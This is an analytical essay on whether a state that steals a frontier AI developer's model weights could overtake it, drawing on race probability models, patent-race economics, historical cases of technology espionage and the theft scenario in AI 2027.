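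The victim's government can use sabotage too, as it does in *AI 2027*. It can attack the data centres that run the stolen model, though it can't force the thief to give the model back, because copies are easy to make and hide. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights at the same level of escalation as covert attacks on training runs. On that view, a government could answer a theft with covert sabotage and regard this as proportionate.

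Deterrence may work less well against a thief than against a state that develops its own model. Building a leading model takes a long training run that rivals can watch for and disrupt, but a thief gets a finished model and can start running it in data centres that look much like those used for ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday ones, but a state that had just stolen a model would have good reason to refuse them. Pooling its chips at one site would speed up the state's research but make the project easier to find and attack.

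If both sides sabotage each other's chips, equal losses hurt the side with fewer chips more. Suppose the victim has 16% of the world's AI compute and the thief has 8%. If each disables chips amounting to 4% of the world total, the victim is left with 12% and the thief with 4%, so the victim goes from having twice as much compute as the thief to three times as much. The thief gains from sabotage only if it can do much more damage than it suffers, or if the victim's government is too afraid of escalation to respond.

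## How luck can change the order

Each side's starting position, research speed and share of effort determine when it is expected to reach the target. Luck can make either side arrive earlier or later, so equal acceleration preserves only the expected order. How much luck can change the order depends mostly on how many separate discoveries the target requires.

### A race of random breakthroughs

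Suppose the two sides start level, the thief is half as fast as the victim (s = 0.5), and whoever makes one breakthrough first wins. If breakthroughs arrive at random, the victim is twice as likely as the thief to make this one in any week, so the thief makes it first one time in three. For other speeds, the thief's chance of making it first is p = s/(1 + s).

If the target requires three breakthroughs, the thief must make three before the victim does. It can do this in three ways:

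- It makes three in a row, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.
- The victim makes one before the thief's third. There are three possible orders, with a total probability of 2/27.
- The victim makes two before the thief's third. There are six possible orders, with a total probability of 8/81.

These add up to 17/81, or 21%. For k breakthroughs, the same reasoning gives

P(thief wins) = Σ C(k − 1 + j, j) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

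where j is the number the victim has made when the thief makes its last, and C counts the possible orders. With ten breakthroughs, the thief's chance falls to 6.5%.

The slower side is less likely to win a race that requires many breakthroughs, because good and bad luck average out. If the victim expects to need 12 months in total, the standard deviation of its arrival date is 12 months with one breakthrough, about 7 with three, just under 4 with ten, and just over 1 with a hundred.

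A head start reduces the thief's chance further. Suppose the victim works alone for the usual three months before the thief can start. If the race depends on a single breakthrough, the victim has a 22% chance of making it in that time. If the victim fails, the three months give it no lead, because in this model a breakthrough is as likely in each new month as in the last. A thief with half the victim's speed then has the same 33% chance as without the head start, so its overall chance is 26%.

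The table gives the thief's chance of winning when the victim expects to need 12 months from the stolen version to the target.

| Thief's speed and start | One breakthrough | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast, level start | 33% | 21% | 6.5% |
| Half as fast, three months behind | 26% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Equally fast, three months behind | 39% | 36% | 28% |
| 1.5 times as fast, three months behind | 47% | 52% | 57% |

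An equally fast thief could never arrive first without luck, but when luck plays a part, it wins more than a quarter of races even when ten breakthroughs are needed. Luck can also help the victim. A thief that is 1.5 times as fast would win this race by a month if progress were steady, but it loses more often than it wins if one breakthrough decides the result.

Here too, a fixed delay helps the developer more when research is faster. An equally fast thief who starts three months late has a 39% chance of winning the one-breakthrough race. If both sides worked four times as fast, that chance would fall to 18%.

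### What patent races add

Economists have studied similar races between firms competing for a patent. In the models of Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chance of discovery, as in the calculations above for a single breakthrough. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) objects that this is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. The assumption that past research has no effect suits most AI research badly, because failed experiments narrow the search and each better model helps to build the next. It might suit a search for one idea when nobody knows where to look.

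Fudenberg and colleagues modeled research races in which experience improves a firm's chances, and found that a tiny lead could decide the outcome. In their simplest model, one firm would profit from doing the research alone, but two firms that both raced to the end would lose money. Both can foresee that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would then have to quit, so it quits at the start to save the expense, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount.

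A thief probably wouldn't give up so easily. The result holds only if racing to the end is unprofitable when both competitors do it, and a state that thinks its survival is at stake may value even a small chance of winning highly. Coming second also has value, since the thief can sell its models or use them for hacking. The thief has also avoided much of the development cost.

The same paper describes two ways for a follower to become the favourite, and both seem closer to AI research. One can occur in a project with several uncertain stages, where a firm that is behind may make a preliminary discovery first and improve its chances so much that the leader drops out. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish this leapfrogging from a less experienced firm getting lucky with the final discovery. In the three-breakthrough race, a thief with half the victim's speed and a level start has a 21% chance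 of winning. Making the first breakthrough raises that to 41%, and also making the second before the victim has made any raises it to 70%.

The other way the order can change depends on secrecy. Suppose each firm can advance one or two steps per period, two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and firms learn of each other's efforts one period late. A follower one step behind may then pay for two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace of one step per period. As the information delay shrinks, the model returns to ε-preemption. AI developers keep much of their progress secret, so this model fits them fairly well. However, a thief that still has spies inside the victim may know more about the victim than the victim knows about the thief, and the model leaves out this asymmetry.

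*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) also studies rivals whose progress is secret and changes at random. In such a race, neither side can be sure who is ahead, even if each knows how many chips the other has.

Rivals may also change their effort during the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. That model left out technological uncertainty. They added it in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), average effort was highest among tied players. If AI developers behave this way, a theft that closes the gap will make the victim work harder, which lowers s. But a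 victim that already uses nearly all its chips for research can add little effort.

A follower can also choose riskier research. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which a follower that is not far behind stays in because a risky move might let it catch up. The thief in the first row of the table also has reason to take risks, because it wins 33% of the time if it can stake everything on one breakthrough but only 6.5% if it has to match the victim through ten.

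### A thief with a fifth of the compute

In the earlier example from the forum user tlevin, a developer eight months from superintelligence races a thief 40 months from it. Both have a model that automates about 90% of AI research tasks, and both need two more steps. Each step takes the developer four months and the thief 20.

Neither side knows these figures, though. The developer's 80% range for its own work is two to eight months a step. The thief has less information about the developer and estimates one to 16 months. The ranges for the thief's work are five times as long. The thief estimates that its own steps take 10 to 40 months each, and the developer estimates that they take five to 80.

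tlevin then treats 5 to 80 months as the developer's estimate of when the thief will reach superintelligence, and 1 to 16 as the thief's estimate for the developer. But these are ranges for one step, and each side has two steps to take. The table doubles them, which is right if a side that is fast or slow on one step is equally fast or slow on the other.

| Who is estimating | Developer's time for both steps | Thief's time for both steps |
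|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4–16 months | 10–160 months |
| Thief | 2–32 months | 20–80 months |

The ranges still overlap, so a weaker form of tlevin's conclusion holds. The developer can imagine taking 16 months while the thief takes 10, and the thief can imagine taking 20 while the developer takes 32. If each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and errors about the two sides are independent, both sides would give the thief about a 9% chance of winning. The chance is lower if one of a side's two steps can be quick while the other is slow, because the two may then offset each other.

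Even 9% is probably too high if the uncertainty comes only from ignorance. Much of that uncertainty is about how hard the steps are, and a step that proves twice as hard would delay both sides. If all the uncertainty were of this kind, the thief would always take five times as long as the developer and could never win.

Luck gives the thief a chance even if both sides know the average speeds exactly. If the race takes two steps and each is a random breakthrough, a thief with a fifth of the developer's speed finishes first 7.4% of the time. tlevin also assumes that speed is proportional to compute. If it rises only with the square root of compute, the thief is 0.45 times as fast as the developer and wins 23% of the time.

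Whether odds like these would frighten a government depends on what it thinks it would lose. In tlevin's example, leaders think a rival's victory might be only somewhat better than extinction. They could easily think a 7% chance of the rival winning justifies racing, even though the developer is a strong favourite. The thief has little reason to give up either, since it may believe it has at least a one in ten chance of winning.

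The correction to the ranges also changes how much time the developer thinks it has before its rival reaches superintelligence. Without the theft, tlevin gives it 17 months, made up of 12 for the rival to build a similar model and five for the rival to get from there to superintelligence. The five should be 10, so the developer would have had 22 months without the theft and has 10 after it, twice as long as tlevin thought. The theft still shortens its time by 12 months, as in tlevin's version.

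### Many small gains or a few large ones

All these odds depend on how many breakthroughs AI progress involves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating to larger ones. They estimate that better methods made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

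This seems to put AI research close to the one-breakthrough column, but a large gain from one discovery can arrive gradually. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a 6.3-fold advantage at one very small scale and a 26-fold advantage with 30 times as much compute. Developers therefore got the benefit over years, as they bought more chips. The same newsletter notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, so their exact percentages deserve little trust.

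The side with more compute is also more likely to make discoveries of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method may look unremarkable in a small test and show its advantage only in a large one. A thief with few chips might therefore have the right idea but abandon it after a small test.

Better data is a steadier source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. These were small models too, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large ones. Ryan Greenblatt suggested to them that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by testing one dataset against another. This work involves many small trials, so its results should depend less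 on luck.

Progress also comes in small pieces in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, an average improvement of less than 5% per record. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the vast majority of records in the contest's medium-sized track also beat the previous one by a modest factor. But the rules fix the task and the approximate size of the model, so nobody could win by inventing a very different kind of AI.

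Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example of a large step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to these models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A thief that found the next improvement of this size before the victim could narrow the gap considerably.

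Several small discoveries can also look like one large one when they take effect together. New methods improve a developer's flagship model only when it trains a new version, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw suspects that OpenAI's sudden gains in 2026 came from two years of accumulated research. If so, the jump reflects the timing of a training run more than a lucky discovery. Two rivals may therefore swap places for a few months because one finished its run first, even if neither has better methods.

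Evidence also suggests that the simple random model understates luck. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied record-breaking results in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks. Records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next. They explain this by the difference between radical and incremental innovation. Each improvement opens the way to more small ones, and progress stalls when these run out. As a result, the number of records varies much more than it would if they arrived independently.

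Persistent luck of this kind helps the slower side. Suppose each side independently has an even chance of working at 1.41 times or 0.71 times its expected pace for the whole race. With ten breakthroughs and a level start, a thief expected to be half as fast wins 16% of the time, compared with 6.5% without persistent luck. However, Yin and Wang found bursts in single tasks, and a large developer works on many problems at once, so a stall on one may coincide with a burst on another.

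In a race of about a year, small gains probably nearly average out, and the main danger to a faster victim is one large breakthrough. Suppose there is an 80% chance that ten ordinary breakthroughs decide the race and a 20% chance that a single large one does. A thief that works at half the victim's speed and starts three months behind then wins about 7% of the time. More than two-thirds of that 7% comes from the case with a single large breakthrough.

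### When the two sides try different things

So far both sides have needed the same discoveries. A thief might also win, without extra speed or a run of quick discoveries, by trying an approach the victim has neglected. Suppose two approaches could reach the target, each with an independent 60% chance of working, and the victim is faster. If both sides try the same approach, the victim reaches the target first whenever it works. If the thief tries the other one, it wins when the victim's approach fails and its own succeeds, which happens 24% of the time.

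Developers seem to make different discoveries. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods specific to one company have reduced the model size needed to reach a fixed benchmark score about as much as progress shared across the industry has. But a private method may be a small refinement of a public one, so this doesn't show that the companies were pursuing fundamentally different approaches.

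A victim with enough compute can protect itself by trying both routes. If it has twice the thief's compute and splits it evenly, it can move as fast as the thief on each route and keep its head start. With five plausible routes, it would need five times the thief's compute to do the same. It could manage with less if it knew which route the thief had chosen, so the thief has good reason to keep that secret.

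The stolen model may make such a bet less likely. Two copies of the same model, given similar problems, will probably generate similar ideas for experiments, so a thief that relies on those ideas may follow the victim's route without meaning to. The thief may need its own researchers or its own model to find a different route.

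## What happened when followers copied leaders

Countries have copied each other's technology for centuries, and in most well-documented cases the copier stayed behind. This supports the symmetric acceleration argument less than it seems to, because countries usually copy when they are short of money, skills or equipment, and a follower with those shortages would probably have stayed behind whatever it stole. A few followers did get ahead, mostly because they had something the leader lacked.

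| Case | What the follower copied | What it lacked | Who led afterwards | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German industry, 1970–1989 | Western documents and samples | Capital, Western equipment | West Germany | The West had more of nearly everything |
| Soviet-bloc mainframes | IBM's design and software | Good chips and disk drives | United States | Component manufacturing |
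| German battleships, 1906–1914 | The general design | Experience with turbines and gunnery equipment | Britain in numbers, Germany in some components | German steel and chemicals |
| Chinese stealth fighters | American design files | Engines, experience | United States, by 12 years | Decades of building combat aircraft |
| Soviet atomic bomb | The plutonium bomb design | Uranium, reactors | United States | The earlier American start |
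| Tu-144 airliner | Some Concorde documents | An efficient engine | Concorde, in service | Soviet haste |
| American cotton mills | Machine designs, skilled workers | Machine builders, at first | Britain, for about a century | Market size, tariffs, local cotton |
| Asian rubber | Seeds | Growing and tapping methods, at first | Asia | No leaf blight, cheap labour |

### East Germany's industrial spies

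The best measurements come from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies and universities and logged the technical information they delivered. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this log, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, to estimate what the spying was worth. An earlier draft with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) counts 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989.

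Stasi evaluators had attached keywords to each item, which the two economists used to match most items to 16 industries. They then compared each industry's total factor productivity, the output it got from given amounts of labour and capital, in East and West. The gap narrowed most in the industries about which informants had delivered the most information, as expected if spying worked, even after allowing for patents, the size of the initial gap and lasting differences between industries.

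The Stasi might have spied hardest where it already expected the East to catch up, so Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at informants who were in place by 1970 and at industries that lost information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than their main method. The stolen information had no clear effect on West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other countries, as one would expect, since East Germany didn't share it with them.

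According to ITIF (2022), an American think tank on technology policy, the published estimate is that one standard deviation more information cut the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson found that without any spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. In the draft's data, East German productivity was about 35% of West Germany's in 1989, so without spying it would have been about 30%.

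Electronics was the Stasi's main target, accounting for about two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry. Productivity in East German electronics still fell from 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have fallen to 15% without the stolen information, so the spying helped a great deal, but West German electronics advanced faster than East Germany could copy it.

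East Germany's failure to overtake West Germany is not a strong test of symmetric acceleration, because East Germany had less capital and a Western embargo kept it from buying advanced equipment. Two other results are more worrying for a victim. The benefit was largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could make better use of what they received. Most of the benefit also came from a few very good items. A thief who is only a few months behind an AI developer and steals its most valuable asset could gain proportionally far more than East Germany did.

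East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that stealing displaced the country's own research. In an interview excerpted by the security news site OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for leading the world. Patent counts may exaggerate the loss, since a firm can't easily patent a design it has stolen. Stealing a model that automates research might instead lead the thief to do more research of its own, because that is how it would get the most from the model.

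The spying was still a good investment. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that its benefit was around 4.6 billion euros in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service's operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks a year.

### Copying IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframe computers that could all run the same programs. A few years later the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy the System/360's architecture instead of continuing their own incompatible designs. They mainly wanted the huge library of programs already written for IBM's machines. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including a System/360. By 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

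The first machines in the joint Soviet-bloc series appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. By then IBM was selling a successor, the System/370. Soviet-bloc versions of that came in the late 1970s, so the lag was still roughly seven years. The programs needed little change because the engineers had reproduced IBM's processor instructions. Chips, disk drives and reliable mass production were much harder to reproduce. This is probably the closest precedent for running stolen weights on inferior hardware.

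Critics and defenders still disagree about whether copying IBM was a mistake. Critics say it deprived promising Soviet designs of resources, including the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer of the 1960s. Defenders reply that the Soviet computer lines had too little software and that factories couldn't make them in large numbers. If the critics are right, the Soviet Union gave up its only chance of taking the lead, since a country that follows IBM's architecture has to wait for IBM to change it.

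East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip went worse. The head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and informants delivered both in 1988. Zeiss presented its first working chips that September but never reached mass production, while Japanese factories were already making millions of such chips. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis writes that copying "hit a wall" at this point, after earlier successes with simpler products.

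### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying a weapon has become harder over the past century. It compares Germany's answer to the British battleship Dreadnought, launched in 1906, with China's answer to the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had few British secrets, and although its navy knew about the new kind of battleship from 1903, it kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany still caught up within three to five years. China had the designs, some wreckage of an earlier American stealth aircraft and years of foreign help, but it struggled for two decades.

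Gilli and Gilli give two reasons for the difference. Modern weapons require skills and equipment that civilian industry doesn't have, whereas in 1906 a country with good steelworks could build a good battleship. And much of the knowledge now lies in the experience of large teams, who could not write it all down. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. Even the United States has trouble reproducing its own weapons. In 2017 the US Air Force looked into restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, and the estimated cost was $10 billion.

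Germany followed Britain in building battleships, but by the First World War its ships were better in several respects, though Britain had many more of them. Krupp, the German steelmaker, made six-inch armour about as effective as eight-inch British armour, and Germany's chemical industry gave its shells better propellant. These advantages came from German industries that were already stronger than Britain's. The case therefore doesn't meet the symmetric acceleration argument's condition that the leader has at least as much of everything as the follower.

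In the Chinese case, hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to some 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, with weaker engines than its designers intended and features that made it easier to detect. Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion trying to build a suitable engine. The American F-22 took about 20 years from the start of the project to its entry into service in 2005, and the J-20 took about as long. China started roughly 12 years after the United States and finished 12 years after it, so the stolen data may have helped China match the American pace but did not close the gap.

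The article drew several replies. Gilli and Gilli had quoted Michael Horowitz as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and he responded with Shahryar Pasandideh in *Correspondence* (2019), which also prints the Gillis' answer. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. The Gillis address this objection in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Farley's point is compatible with symmetric acceleration, which concerns only the thief and the victim. A thief that steals from the leading AI developer could still overtake the developers in second and third place.

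China has done better since 2019. It has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and at least two newer Chinese stealth designs were flying by the end of 2024. Meanwhile, the United States has built more than a thousand F-35s, a later stealth fighter than the F-22. China's J-20s outnumber the F-22s partly because the United States stopped making the F-22, for reasons unrelated to espionage.

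Missing equipment can also be easier to get than missing experience. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how to make quiet submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to cut them. In the 1980s it bought some from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls. An AI thief short of chips might get around export controls in a similar way, but it would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips rather than a few machines.

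### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which spies including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years.

The Soviet Union was already four years behind the United States at the first controlled chain reaction, which American physicists achieved in December 1942 and Soviet physicists in December 1946. Each country then took about 32 months to test its first bomb. That is close to the equal speed that the symmetric acceleration argument describes, but the Soviet Union had a poorer economy and was rebuilding after a ruinous war. The stolen design probably made up for that disadvantage.

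Espionage couldn't provide uranium or the reactors that turn it into plutonium, and the need for these limited the Soviet schedule more than the bomb's design did. Soviet physicists were already developing their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one. They tested a copy of the American design first because they knew it would work, and tested their own in 1951. Stealing a design that is certain to work can therefore delay a better one, although here the delay didn't change who was first.

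The Soviet Union trailed the United States by three years on the hydrogen bomb, compared with four on the atomic bomb, and theft contributed less. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas that turned out not to work, and he was in prison before the Americans found the two-stage design that did. The United States tested a two-stage device in November 1952. The Soviet Union reached the same design largely through its own research and tested it in November 1955.

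On some measures the Soviet Union was ahead. Its smaller, single-stage bomb of August 1953 used lithium deuteride, a solid fuel that makes hydrogen bombs practical to carry. The Americans first tested that fuel in 1954. In the 1955 test, the Soviet Union became the first country to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States. If the target was a deliverable two-stage bomb, the follower arguably won. It succeeded because its own physicists were strong, and it had little useful to copy on this problem.

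The first Soviet test also made the leader work harder. The hydrogen bomb had been a low priority in the United States since 1946, but five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. If espionage brought the Soviet test forward by a year or two, it may also have brought forward the American hydrogen bomb.

### Followers that got ahead

The Soviet Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before the British-French Concorde. Soviet agents had collected Concorde documents, and in 1965 French authorities arrested the head of the Soviet airline's Paris office on suspicion of doing so. But the two aircraft had different wings and engine layouts, and unlike Concorde's engines, the Tu-144's needed extra fuel injected into the exhaust to hold supersonic speed. State money and a political deadline probably contributed more to the early flight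 than copying did.

The Tu-144 flew before Concorde, but it was far from ready for service, and its designers largely rebuilt it afterwards. One of the rebuilt aircraft crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The Tu-144 carried passengers on a single route for seven months, ending in 1978, whereas Concorde carried them for 27 years. So the follower overtook the leader in reaching a first flight, but not in building a working airline service. An AI thief could similarly reach a benchmark score first by accepting a model that is too unreliable to use.

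The American cotton industry is a better example of lasting success. In the late eighteenth century Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left anyway in 1789, having memorized the designs, and built working spinning machines in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811, then had a power loom built in Massachusetts. Glitz and Meyersson quote the historian Doron Ben-Atar's judgement that the United States became the leading industrial power "by illicitly appropriating" European inventions.

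Theft explains only part of the growth of American cotton mills. Copying was essential at the start, and Americans would have taken much longer to invent the machines themselves. But Britain was still the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth in 1913, more than 120 years after Slater's first machines. American mills grew because they had a large, expanding home market, tariffs that kept out British cloth, and cotton from the South, which enslaved people grew until 1865. Expensive labour also gave mill owners a reason to adopt machines that needed fewer workers, and Americans invented some of those machines.

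Rubber is the clearest case of a follower displacing a leader with something taken from it. In 1876 an Englishman, Henry Wickham, shipped about 70,000 rubber seeds from the Brazilian Amazon to Kew Gardens in London. Many Brazilians regard this as theft, though he probably broke no law. Kew raised seedlings and sent them to British colonies in Asia. By about 1913, plantations there were producing more rubber than the Amazon's wild trees, and Brazil's rubber boom collapsed.

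Brazil fell behind the Asian plantations even though it never lost its rubber trees, whereas a version of the symmetric acceleration argument would have predicted that it stayed ahead. Brazil could not grow the trees densely because a native fungus, South American leaf blight, spreads quickly between trees planted close together. Henry Ford's attempt to run plantations in the Amazon from the late 1920s failed largely because of the blight. Asia had no leaf blight, and its plantations also had cheap migrant labour and plenty of British capital.

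Even with that advantage, the plantations took nearly four decades to overtake the leader. Rubber trees need several years to mature, and planters had to learn how to tap them without killing them. The American cotton industry took even longer. Advantages that take decades to have an effect would matter little in an AI race lasting a year or two.

### Why leaders sometimes adopt new technology late

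In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) propose a theory in which success causes a leader to fall behind. They use it to explain why industrial leadership passed from the Netherlands to Britain and then to the United States. Dutch income per person was about 53% above Britain's in 1700 and 12% below it in 1820. The three economists suggest that the poorer English had a reason to take up cotton spinning, whereas the Dutch, who were doing well from shipping, banking and trade, had little.

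Their model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers who are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, productivity A₁(K) rises with K, the country's accumulated experience of the current technology, but each addition to experience raises it by less than the last. Britain starts ahead and makes only manufactured goods, while America produces only food, so Britain keeps learning and its lead grows. If a share μ of all spending goes on manufactured goods, with μ above one half, British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages.

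Then a new technology appears. It is better than the old one for equally experienced users, but a beginner's productivity with it, A₂(0), is lower than what Britain already gets from the old one. British firms therefore ignore it. American firms adopt it if their lower wages outweigh the lower productivity, which requires

A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ

where K is Britain's experience. If μ is 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times American wages, so the new technology only has to start at more than two-thirds of Britain's productivity. Suppose a British worker makes 100 units with the old technology and an American beginner makes 70 with the new one. Each unit then costs about 5% less to make in America. As American firms gain experience, they pass 100 units, while Britain's mature technology barely improves.

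British firms could avoid this by accepting a few bad years with the new technology. In the model none of them does, because the experience one firm gains spreads to every other firm in the country. Each firm is better off keeping the old technology until others have made the new one worthwhile, so no firm switches, even though this is bad for Britain.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this kind of overtaking:

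- Wages in the leading country are much higher than in the follower.
- The new technology looks unproductive to people experienced with the old one.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology has much more room to improve.

History fits these conditions only loosely. American mills adopted ring spinning, a faster way of making yarn, well before most British mills did. This seems to fit the theory, except that American mills paid higher wages than British ones, the opposite of what the first condition requires.

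A developer whose research-automating model has been stolen doesn't fit the theory either, because the stolen model is the new technology, and the developer built it and already uses it. The developer is also a single company that keeps most of what it learns, so it has more reason than a British cotton firm to adopt a new method that works badly at first. An older theory about companies by Jennifer Reinganum, which Brezis and colleagues contrast with their own model, fits a little better. In it, a monopolist may put less effort into innovation than its challengers because it already profits from the old product. However, leading AI developers replace their own products every few months, so this effect is probably weak while competition among them lasts.

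Theft may even make leapfrogging less likely. Suppose that, in the economic model, America could steal all of Britain's experience with the old technology. America would become as productive as Britain, the wage gap would disappear, and American firms would have the same reason as British ones to ignore the new technology. Likewise, a thief that has just obtained one of the world's best AI models may be less inclined to use its chips on a different kind of AI that performs worse at first.

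The theory would apply if a later kind of AI started out worse than the victim's existing models but had more potential. A developer with paying customers, and with software and staff suited to its current designs, might hesitate to switch. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could pay firms to adopt a technology before it is profitable. A state backing the thief could do this, and so could the victim's government.

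### How a stolen model differs from a stolen design

Most of these followers struggled to turn stolen information into a working product. China's copy of a Russian fighter at one point reportedly needed an engine overhaul every 30 flying hours, while the original needed one every 400. A copied AI model, however, gives the same answers as the original once it is running properly, even if the thief lacks the know-how to build a successor. Gilli and Gilli's explanation for China's slow progress therefore applies less to using a stolen model than to improving it or making the chips it runs on.

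The closest precedents are IBM's software and the rubber seeds because, like a stolen AI model, they were easy to multiply once the follower had them. The Soviet bloc ran the software on worse machines and stayed behind. The British overtook Brazil after planting the seeds in better conditions. For a thief with a stolen AI model, the equivalent of those machines and growing conditions is mainly computing power. Two such different cases can't prove anything, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that a thief with fewer chips than the victim will probably stay behind.

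No earlier theft gave the follower something that could do research. Slater and Fuchs came nearest, because they carried expert knowledge and could answer questions about it. Slater also trained other people, but he was one person and the training took years. A thief with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a research-automating model to work on whatever it lacked, including the unwritten knowledge that held China back. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in engineering, but AI did little research of its own then. The historical cases can't show how quickly automated researchers would rebuild missing know-how, or whether the victim's own copies would move further ahead in the meantime.

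## A worked case: the stolen model in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, is the most detailed published account of such a theft. The AI Futures Project released it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its figures are guesses, so they can't show that a real thief would stay behind, but they are specific enough to test against the condition for overtaking.

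### The theft and its numbers

In the AI 2027 scenario, a Chinese company called DeepCent is six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. China's intelligence agencies think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders debate whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the American government responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage.

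By August, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace and is two months behind. Its AIs give it a progress multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. If nobody slows down, DeepCent is three months behind in November and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December.

| Quantity | What the story gives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up delay (d) | DeepCent uses its chips almost as well as American companies "within a month or so" | 1 month |
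| Head start (h) | No figure | 0 to 1 month |
| Relative speed (s) | Half the pace, with half the compute | 0.5 |
| Remaining time (T) | February to December 2027 | 10 months |

The delay is short, considering that the thief has older chips of several kinds. A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that the stolen model itself does most of the work of getting them to run well. *AI 2027* doesn't state the size of OpenBrain's head start, so it has to be inferred. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the stolen copy is almost up to date. But in March OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs that lead to the next model, Agent-3, and some of that research was presumably under way when the theft happened.

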